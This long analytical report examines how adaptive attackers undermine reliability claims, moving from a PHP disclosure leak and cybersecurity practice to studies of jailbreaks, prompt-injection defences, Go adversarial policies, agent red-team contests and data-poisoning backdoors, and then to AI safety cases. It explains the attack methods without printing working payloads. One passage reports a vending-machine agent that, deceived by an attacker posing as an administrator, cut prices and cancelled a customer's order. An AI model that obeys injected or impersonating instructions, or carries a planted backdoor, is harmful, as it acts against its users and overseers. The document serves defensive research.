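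On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which used AI tools in its work, reported that attackers could exploit both flaws. The maintainers prepared fixes and shared them in confidence with companies that distribute PHP, so that everyone could update at the same time on 21 October. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, one day before the planned release, when a forum user posted their reference numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user did not know about the restrictions. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the distributor Chainguard shipped the fix several hours early, which let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

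None of the people who knew about the flaws wanted to help attackers. But the fix required many people to know, and any of them could reveal the secret through carelessness or because they judged the risks differently. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified shipping the fix early, but *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) replies that those reports are unreliable.

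The dates suggest that secrecy was already failing. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, three days before the forum post. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fixes. If these reports are right, either someone had leaked the flaws earlier or an attacker had found them independently. Independent discovery is plausible, since OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws in their own audits.

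Knowledge of the flaws helped defenders as well as attackers. European and British authorities told organizations to prepare, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could update. Going offline was safe for most of them, but it also served anyone who wanted those sites unavailable (assumption 8). Arghire describes mass activity soon after the fixes came out, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports few signs of large-scale success. The two accounts are compatible because attackers can make many attempts without breaking into many servers.

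Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was an overreaction. Whittaker (2026) thinks defenders largely averted a wave of break-ins, as described in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Nobody can settle this from the outcome alone, since a successful warning and a false alarm both end with little damage. The danger also continues. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) disclosed a version too old to get the official fix. The true number may be higher because many servers do not disclose their version. Another estimate is that half of all vulnerable systems may never receive the fix.

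### Learning from attacks as aviation learns from accidents

Aviation became safer partly because people report mistakes and others study them. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

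Security researchers have long proposed copying aviation's near-miss reporting and independent accident investigations. In 2017, Jonathan Bair, Steven Bellovin and colleagues suggested that regulators reward companies for reporting near misses, which are less embarrassing than successful attacks and less likely to lead to lawsuits. In *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (2021), Rob Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler reported on workshops about adapting the aviation model, including investigations by an independent board.

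The SolarWinds attack prompted the US government to try the second idea. A presidential order of May 2021 created the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members were officials and industry experts with other full-time jobs. Unlike accident investigators, they could not compel anyone to give evidence. The order required them to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but they instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and never produced a report on SolarWinds.

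The board completed three reviews. The last, published in April 2024, examined how Chinese attackers had read the email of senior American officials after obtaining a digital key from Microsoft. The State Department noticed them because its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mail. The board blamed a "cascade of avoidable errors" at Microsoft and found that the company still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key, conclusions that a company reviewing itself would have had little reason to publish.

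In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board had published three reports in three years, too few to judge whether such boards make attacks rarer. Its history shows that it depended on the cooperation of the companies it examined and the goodwill of the government that appointed it.

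A more basic difficulty is that attackers also read the reports and can use a published weakness against everyone who has not yet fixed it. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* describes a flaw in the website software WordPress that attackers began exploiting 90 minutes after the fix appeared in July 2026. If users install a fix at a steady rate and half have it within a week, more than 99% are still unprotected after 90 minutes.

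Publication therefore helps most when defenders can act on a lesson faster than attackers can, or when the attackers already know it. CERT Polska's August report could help both attackers and defenders. The group that attacked the heating plant already knew the route through the private network, but other groups could learn it from the report. CERT Polska had found the same risky configuration to be common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. But network operators who had never heard of the route had no reason to close it, and the report explains how.

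Confidential reporting avoids some of this conflict, which Schulman also described inside organizations. In the case of the small Polish plant, for example, CERT Polska recognized the attack from a report that did not need to be made public. CERT Polska concludes that organizations should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is similar to the aviation practice of reporting near misses.

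But a confidential collection of weaknesses is itself worth attacking. In January 2024 intruders broke into a system in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA held security assessments and plans from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken data, but it had to warn the plants of a possible theft. A reporting scheme for cyber attacks would have to collect less data, delete it sooner and protect it better than NASA has to with pilots' reports.

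### The nuclear navy's rules on Pentagon networks

The best-known attempt to bring high-reliability practices to computer security came from the American military. Admiral James Winnefeld, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, wrote about it with two co-authors. Winnefeld, Kirchhoff and Upton (2015), in *Cybersecurity's Human Factor*, propose that companies copy six principles from the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which has run reactors at sea since the 1950s without a reactor accident:

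- integrity, which includes owning up to mistakes;
- depth of knowledge about the system;
- following procedures;
- forceful backup, in which colleagues check and challenge one another;
- a questioning attitude;
- formality in communication.

Their argument begins with human error, since many attacks succeed because an administrator has left a known weakness open or a user has broken a rule. Hackers got into the bank JPMorgan Chase, for instance, through a server that nobody had updated to require a second proof of identity. Later cases fit this pattern. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Unaddressed Gap in Cybersecurity* blames outdated Windows software for a 2017 attack that led to 19,000 cancelled appointments in Britain's National Health Service. The Polish attackers relied on factory passwords and on remote access without a second proof of identity. Naval discipline would have closed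 all these routes, and organizations that lack it can gain a great deal by adopting it.

The article's figures are weaker support than they look. Winnefeld and colleagues report that from September 2014 to June 2015 the military repelled more than 30 million known malicious attacks at the edges of its networks, or about 100,000 a day. According to the article's abstract, which Finch Capital reposted, of the "small number" that got through, fewer than 0.1% compromised systems in any way.

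The abstract does not say how many attacks got through. If one attack in 1,000 got through, 30,000 did, and 0.1% of those is 30 compromises. If one in 100 got through, the same percentage allows 300. Most attacks on any large network are automated attempts that basic defences stop, so the total mainly measures the volume of those attempts. The count also covers only known attacks. A SolarWinds customer using the same method in the summer of 2020 could have reported millions of repelled attacks and no compromise while the intruders were inside its network.

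The figures also have no baseline. Winnefeld and colleagues credit the military with a marked improvement, but to show how much the six principles contributed, they would need comparable counts from before the programme or from similar networks without it. New equipment and a simpler network design arrived in the same years. In late July 2015, weeks after the period they counted, intruders got into the unclassified email system of the Joint Chiefs' staff, and the Pentagon took it offline for about two weeks. One break-in does not refute the programme, but it shows that a count of repelled attacks is a poor guide to whether the next attack will succeed.

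Critics have questioned both the remedy and how far it reached. In a commentary published by CNAS (2017), the author accepts Winnefeld's advice to train people better but argues that more training will not be enough. In *How Do You Fix a Flying Computer?*, Herr, Porada and colleagues (2020) describe a very different culture around the software that supports the F-35 fighter. Officials worried that realistic tests of the whole system would disrupt operations and development, so testers worked in isolated laboratories that could not reproduce every way into the system. Some flaws found in early tests remained years later.

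Mock attacks provide evidence that counts of repelled attacks cannot. Congress's auditors reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in weapon systems under development. In one case, two testers got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. These findings don't contradict the claims of Winnefeld and his co-authors, who described networks rather than weapon systems. But the Pentagon could test those claims the same way, by having comparable red teams attack its networks before and after staff training.

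The six principles may also work less well against attackers who adapt. Goldsworthy argues in a student essay, *An analysis of the HRO approach to risk management*, that a determined attacker who meets one obstacle looks for another way. The Polish attacks only partly support this. At the small heating plant, the attackers failed to log in to the firewall and went on to explore the rest of the network. At the wind farms, when their partly automated attack failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network.

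A questioning attitude should hold up better against attackers than following procedures. Procedures close known weaknesses, but the SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a procedure that those victims followed correctly. People can question something odd without knowing the attack in advance, as FireEye staff did when they asked about a second phone and Freund did when he investigated half a second of delay.

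## Experiments on machine-learning systems with attackers who adapt

Researchers can give one copy of a machine-learning model ordinary inputs and let an attacker choose the inputs for an identical copy. Any difference in how often the copies fail comes from the inputs. Researchers cannot make the same comparison with a warship, because other conditions also change between a quiet week and an attack. The machine-learning experiments are therefore the cleanest evidence of how an adversary affects a reliability figure, although the attackers work under laboratory conditions.

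The experiments use four kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from.

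### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Let L(x) be the loss on an input x, which is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Two different questions about the model then have different answers:

average-case loss = E[L(x)], where x comes at random from the operational profile

worst-case loss = max L(x), where an attacker picks x from a set A of possible inputs

Accuracy is one minus the loss, so a single bad input in A reduces worst-case accuracy to zero.

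With images, researchers usually combine an average with a worst case. They draw ordinary images x at random, let the attacker make the most damaging small change d to each, and average the resulting loss L, which gives E[max L(x + d)]. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attacker can make it misclassify 900 of those 950 with small changes, its accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

A tester can estimate the average by sampling, but A is normally far too large to search completely for the worst case. Testers therefore run an attack and record the worst result it finds, so a weak attack makes a poor defence look good. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that such a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

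In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples aimed at image classifiers. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of the nine made it hard for standard attacks to find the changes to an input that would fool the classifier, but such changes still existed. The three researchers broke six of these seven defences completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen newer defences, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen for their teaching value, so the result does not show what share of all defences would fail.

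Adversarial training, in which developers generate fresh attacks throughout training, withstood adaptive attackers better than other methods. It makes a model meaningfully more robust, but only to the kinds of input changes used in those attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of language-model defences tested them by replaying a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, suspected that these developers were repeating the old mistake. The team picked twelve defences of four types: instructions that tell the model which text to trust, training on known attacks, separate detectors that screen inputs or outputs, and hidden checks that an injected instruction should disturb.

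The researchers attacked most of the prompt-injection defences with a search program. A language model proposed an attack, the program recorded how the defended system responded, and the model used that feedback to improve the attack, for up to 800 tries. For other defences, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. They checked the successes by hand because automated attackers sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of defeating the defence.

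Most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a published failure rate of 2%, compared with 96% in the new tests. Data Sentinel, a detector with a hidden check, had missed almost no attacks in its developers' own tests, but the new attack got past it every time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.

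The search program's results allow a closer comparison, because Nasr and colleagues tested several defences on the same models in the same 80 scenarios. The table gives the share of prompt injections that succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed with each defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attacks | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attacks | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
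|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
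| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A tester who relied on them would have concluded that the model was safe without any defence, although an adaptive attacker could get through in three out of four scenarios. The past record did not predict the future (assumption 4) because the fixed attacks had been written for older models.

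Some defences helped. Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a gap too large to be chance with 80 scenarios, but it hardly helped Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard stopped more attacks on Gemini than any other defence in the table, but the model then completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. A detector stops by blocking a suspicious input, which does little harm only if the task did not need that input (assumption 8). Combining several detectors did not solve the problem, because the attacks could get past all of them together (assumption 2).

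People did better than the search program. Over 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, without knowing which models or defences they faced. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 20. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the program had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program's 69%.

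Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attacks would nearly always have failed against it. Systems with these defences decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted material, so an injected instruction cannot add a new action. A fibre-optic drone is protected in a similar way, because it has no radio link to jam. However, these systems cannot handle tasks in which the next step depends on what they read, such as carrying out the requests in an email.

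### A Go program that beats every human

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. The attack worked even though the board game Go seems an easier place to build a defence, since the rules allow a limited set of moves and the best programs play far better than any person. The attacking program is a poor player that amateurs can beat. It wins by luring KataGo into a blunder involving large ring-shaped groups of stones, and human experts can learn to do the same without a computer.

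Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was training on positions from the attack, which KataGo's developer had already begun. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat that attacker. The third was a Go program built on a different type of neural network. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query the defended program freely but could not see its internal settings. More search steps per move make a Go program stronger, and KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than any human.

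| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Search steps per move by the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Program after nine rounds, against the last round's attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| Program after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
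| Program after nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Program with a different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

Training worked against attacks the program had already faced. KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, and the program that went through nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to earlier attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The defended programs had learned to handle only particular versions of it, whereas a person who understands the ring can cope with all of them about equally well.

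Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. But within the nine rounds, finding each new attack took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist it. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a full defence may be possible if researchers can find a large enough variety of attacks with little computing. The fall from 81% to 4% with more search also shows that a defence can make one attack impractical and still leave the program open to others.

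Using a different network did not remove the weakness, so the way these programs learn is a likely cause. They improve by playing against themselves, which prepares them well for strong conventional players but poorly for someone searching for a blind spot.

### A public contest against AI agents

Attackers can gain more from language models that can use tools, because a successful attack can make the model take an action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people tried to make 22 models break explicit rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

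The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. They repeatedly got every model to break its rules, for every type of forbidden behaviour. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they used the chat directly and in 27.1% when they hid instructions in outside material. An AI office assistant that reads emails from strangers is therefore at greater risk than one that only talks to its owner (assumption 3).

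Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. These figures describe an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. By contrast, Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, found that automated attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only their first attempt counted, before they had seen any response. The models and scenarios were different, so the gap cannot be attributed to preparation alone, but a test that allows one unprepared attempt will miss whatever an attacker learns from further attempts.

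Attacks often worked on several models, particularly when they had first worked on one that was hard to break. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. An organization that uses one model to check another may therefore have less redundancy than it thinks.

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability, and GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. A buyer therefore could not infer a model's resistance to attack from its score on ordinary tests.

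### How few documents can poison a model

Poisoning happens before anyone tests the finished model. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed the training text with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only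 when the attacker's signal is present.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Under the older assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length, about 600 times as many.

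A smaller experiment on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, gave a similar result. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The models behaved normally without the trigger, and even with a phrase that resembled it, so tests based on ordinary use would almost certainly have missed the backdoor.

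Souly and colleagues' finding is strong for what they measured, but their experiments differ considerably from an attack on a commercial product. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, and the gibberish does limited damage. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened some backdoors, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted early would survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

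An attacker who writes a prompt injection can study the finished defence first, but one who poisons training data has to commit to an attack before the developer inspects the data and the model. Developers can take advantage of this if they search for a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions.

### Training against an opponent who improves

If models fail because they were trained only against old attacks, developers can train them against an opponent that keeps improving. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each had to adapt to the other. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

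They then ran jailbreaking programs that adapt to their target and were not used in the training. The success rates of the two programs that write readable text fell from 42–49% to 7–13%. A third program, which produces strings of nonsense characters, succeeded against Qwen 62% of the time before the training and 25% afterwards. This drop was proportionally smaller, as one would expect from training that used only readable attacks.

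The training also reduced Llama's compliance with one set of harmless prompts from 99% to 70%, though Llama became slightly more helpful on another set. Qwen's compliance with the first set fell only from 100% to 94%.

Paulus and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which the history of Topgun lacks. They trained one copy of Qwen against an attacker that kept improving and another against an attacker whose skill they had frozen. On one set of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the first copy and 16.6% against the second. On another set the rates were 10% and 15%, and on a third they were nearly equal. Training against the improving attacker protected the model better, but how much better depended heavily on the test.

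*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a far larger scale, in which OpenAI trained an attacking model against several defending models at once. The attacker could change one item that the defender read, such as a search result, and could test attacks before submitting one. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for valid successes and the defenders for resisting while still finishing their tasks. With only one opponent, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, but a varied set of opponents made it look for each one's weakness. Attacks tailored to one model often failed on others, so using different models can provide some redundancy, even though attacks in the 2025 contest frequently transferred between models.

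OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then its latest model. The gains were large:

- One of GPT-Red's strongest tricks was to plant text that resembled the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%.
- In scenarios from a public contest on prompt injection in late 2025, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted all the attacks that people had written for that contest.
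- On the most difficult attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89%.

The perfect score against human attacks is the weakest of these results because it comes from replaying a fixed list, the method that misled earlier developers. The under-4% figure is more informative because GPT-Red could adapt to the new model. However, GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, so the test shows how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

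GPT-Red is also evidence of how quickly attackers are improving. In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people as a group did better than the search program. In the scenarios from the late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants even though it could not try out its attacks, and GPT-Red did far better. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Attackers who once had to recruit skilled people may soon need only a capable model, which defenders can also use for testing.

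### Measuring a defence in hours

A success rate depends on how hard the attackers try, so some testers measure the effort instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. For requests related to biological weapons, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

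That increase is about fortyfold but amounts to one working day, so it would deter many casual users but not a determined group. Two models from different points in time cannot establish a trend for the whole industry, because developers protect some subjects much more heavily than others.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's detectors, which screen both questions and answers. In early tests of how much effort it took to defeat them, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public. Over 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in a week, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge.

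These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues. A defence can be beatable and still take hundreds of hours to beat, which gives the defender time to notice the attack. But a crowd's total hours are a poor guide to how long a single skilled attacker would need, because many of the crowd are beginners. The first person to succeed can also tell everyone else how, and the next attack may then take minutes.

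### How realistic the attackers are

Laboratory attackers often have advantages that real ones lack. Some see the target's internal numbers, and others receive a detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Laboratory tests also lack protections such as closing an account after repeated suspicious messages or having a person review a payment before it goes out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out such protections, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice.

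The benefit of the extra access varies. Against MELON on one model, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without being told about the defence and 95% with a full description of it. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped, but much less than its designers needed. Successful searches were also short, with a median of 13 to 110 tries before the first success, depending on the model and defence. A real attacker could spread that many tries over a few days or several accounts.

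These experiments also impose limits that real attackers can ignore. The contests lasted weeks and offered prizes that were small compared with what a criminal group could steal or a government could spend. The search program stopped after 800 tries and never restarted, and GPT-Red could alter only one tool response or a small set of files. The rules may therefore make a system look weaker or stronger than it would be in use, so readers need to check them before applying the percentages to a real deployment.

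One test, under conditions closer to ordinary use, targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices through a chat service. GPT-Red received a description of the machine and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. This is a single case with low stakes, but the attack worked on a live system about which GPT-Red had only partial information.

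Most AI red teams concentrate on the model and pay less attention to the system around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on teams that test computer networks. None of the AI papers reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software, and none of the network papers reported attacking an AI component. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of target, so Sinha and colleagues want joint teams that imitate particular adversaries under agreed rules, as network testers already do.

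They also warn that developers cannot always fix what a red team finds. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability by changing a few lines, but after more than a decade of research nobody has a general fix for adversarial examples. The practical response is to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to limit what it can do when that happens, for instance by not giving it access to payments.

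Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, similarly criticize testers for spending too much effort on finding clever flaws in a finished model. They want red teams to question a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all, and they point out that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. The break-ins at Polish energy sites fit this description, since the attackers relied largely on factory passwords. Someone who wanted to misuse an AI agent might likewise find it easier to steal an administrator's password than to write a prompt injection, and a red team that tests only the model would never try to steal the password.

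## What current AI safety documents assume about attackers

A red team tries the attacks its instructions allow, and those instructions usually depend on written assumptions about who the attackers are. In AI, such assumptions appear in example safety cases, government guidance, an EU code of practice, and the reports developers publish with new models. Engineers in older industries had to decide who the attackers were earlier, when they added attackers to safety arguments that had dealt only with accidents.

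### Safety cases that include an attacker

Railways, offshore oil platforms, nuclear plants and military systems all need explicit safety cases. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue that the hazards in such a case stay the same if someone may attack the system, but engineers can no longer rely on a "benevolent threat model" when they judge how likely a hazard is to cause an accident.

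An ordinary safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump divides the main claim into two: that the pump works properly now and that it will keep doing so. These depend on smaller claims, for instance that staff know how to use the pump and that the supplier delivers the same device that the evaluators examined. An attacker can make such claims false. For example, someone in the supply chain may alter the pump, or tamper with a testing tool so that it hides the faults it finds.

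The argument can also fail when every part the engineers checked works correctly. In an example from the University of York, a vehicle's laser sensors detect an obstacle, but an attacker sends false data to the software that sets the speed, and the vehicle hits the obstacle (assumption 3). The attacker could also trigger the emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is dangerous (assumption 8).

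Bloomfield and colleagues want a safety case to name the attackers, their resources, and any outside protection it relies on. They add a claim that the system does not leak information useful to an attacker (assumption 6), and they expect attacks to undermine the independence of safety barriers (assumption 2). The claim about the future changes most, because security controls weaken as attackers improve, so owners may have to replace equipment long before it wears out (assumption 4).

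The pump example is only a sketch, and Bloomfield and colleagues did not measure whether safety cases of this kind prevent attacks. Britain's National Protective Security Authority nevertheless supports the principle, and its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. But *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from SCSC, an association of safety engineers, still found little guidance on how to structure a joint argument for safety and security.

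### An example for AI misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed argument from an imaginary AI developer whose assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, for instance by developing a pathogen. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

The attacker is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. To find out how much the safeguards slow such a person down, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past them and records how long this takes. The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

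R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. Safeguards reduce R by making each level of success take longer. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes an extra time E(r), then

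p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Suppose that 100 people a year make an attempt, and that an assistant without safeguards gives anyone who works for 30 days a 10% chance of success. If 40 of them work that long, four succeed on average. If safeguards add 60 days and only five people would work for 90 days, the average falls to 0.5. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that such people would have caused without the assistant.

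Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind this calculation and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent. If it is false, the error matters less here than it did for backup safeguards, because the average number of successes is the same whether attackers succeed separately or all at once. A shared method is the greater danger. If someone posts a universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days may shrink to almost nothing for every attacker, and the average in the example returns to four.

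To address this danger in the safety case, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to use what they learn. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month of identifying it, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

These figures leave the developer about two months to discover the jailbreak. The red team keeps searching after release, including on black markets, but a group could keep its method private. Most intruders in the industrial and software attacks described earlier stayed hidden for longer than two months. A jailbreak should be easier to notice than those intrusions because the attacker has to send every request through the developer's systems.

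The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt or when they start. Attackers who choose when to act would break this assumption (assumption 1). If a working jailbreak triples the number of attempts, the risk will cross the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that take only a few days as an open problem, because a developer probably could not react in time.

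They give much less attention to two other routes. They consider data poisoning implausible because nobody who might poison a model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. They also think it unlikely that anyone outside the developer is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but this does not refute the first argument, which is about motive rather than difficulty. The second argument does not cover the developer's own staff (assumption 7). An employee who leaked the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would let other people run it without monitoring.

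### British guidance and the European code

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, based their example on the institute's general advice. The institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers take five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. The institute considers it valuable for developers to name the attackers and any assumptions, but leaves the choice of attacker to them. A developer could therefore complete all five steps and be ready only for a weak attacker.

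The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that new ways around safeguards are likely to appear once many more people can attack them, so the institute does not treat a test before release as permanent evidence that safeguards work.

The EU has set more definite terms for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers over these models were due to begin in August 2026.

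The chapter's glossary, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, defines a minimum outside attacker that developers should defend their models against. This attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals that spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the target. The definition works much like the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

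It has a similar gap because it names only "non-state" attackers. Developers must also consider "other expected threat actors", but they decide who those are. Governments or groups linked to them were the main suspects in several of the break-ins at power companies and software suppliers.

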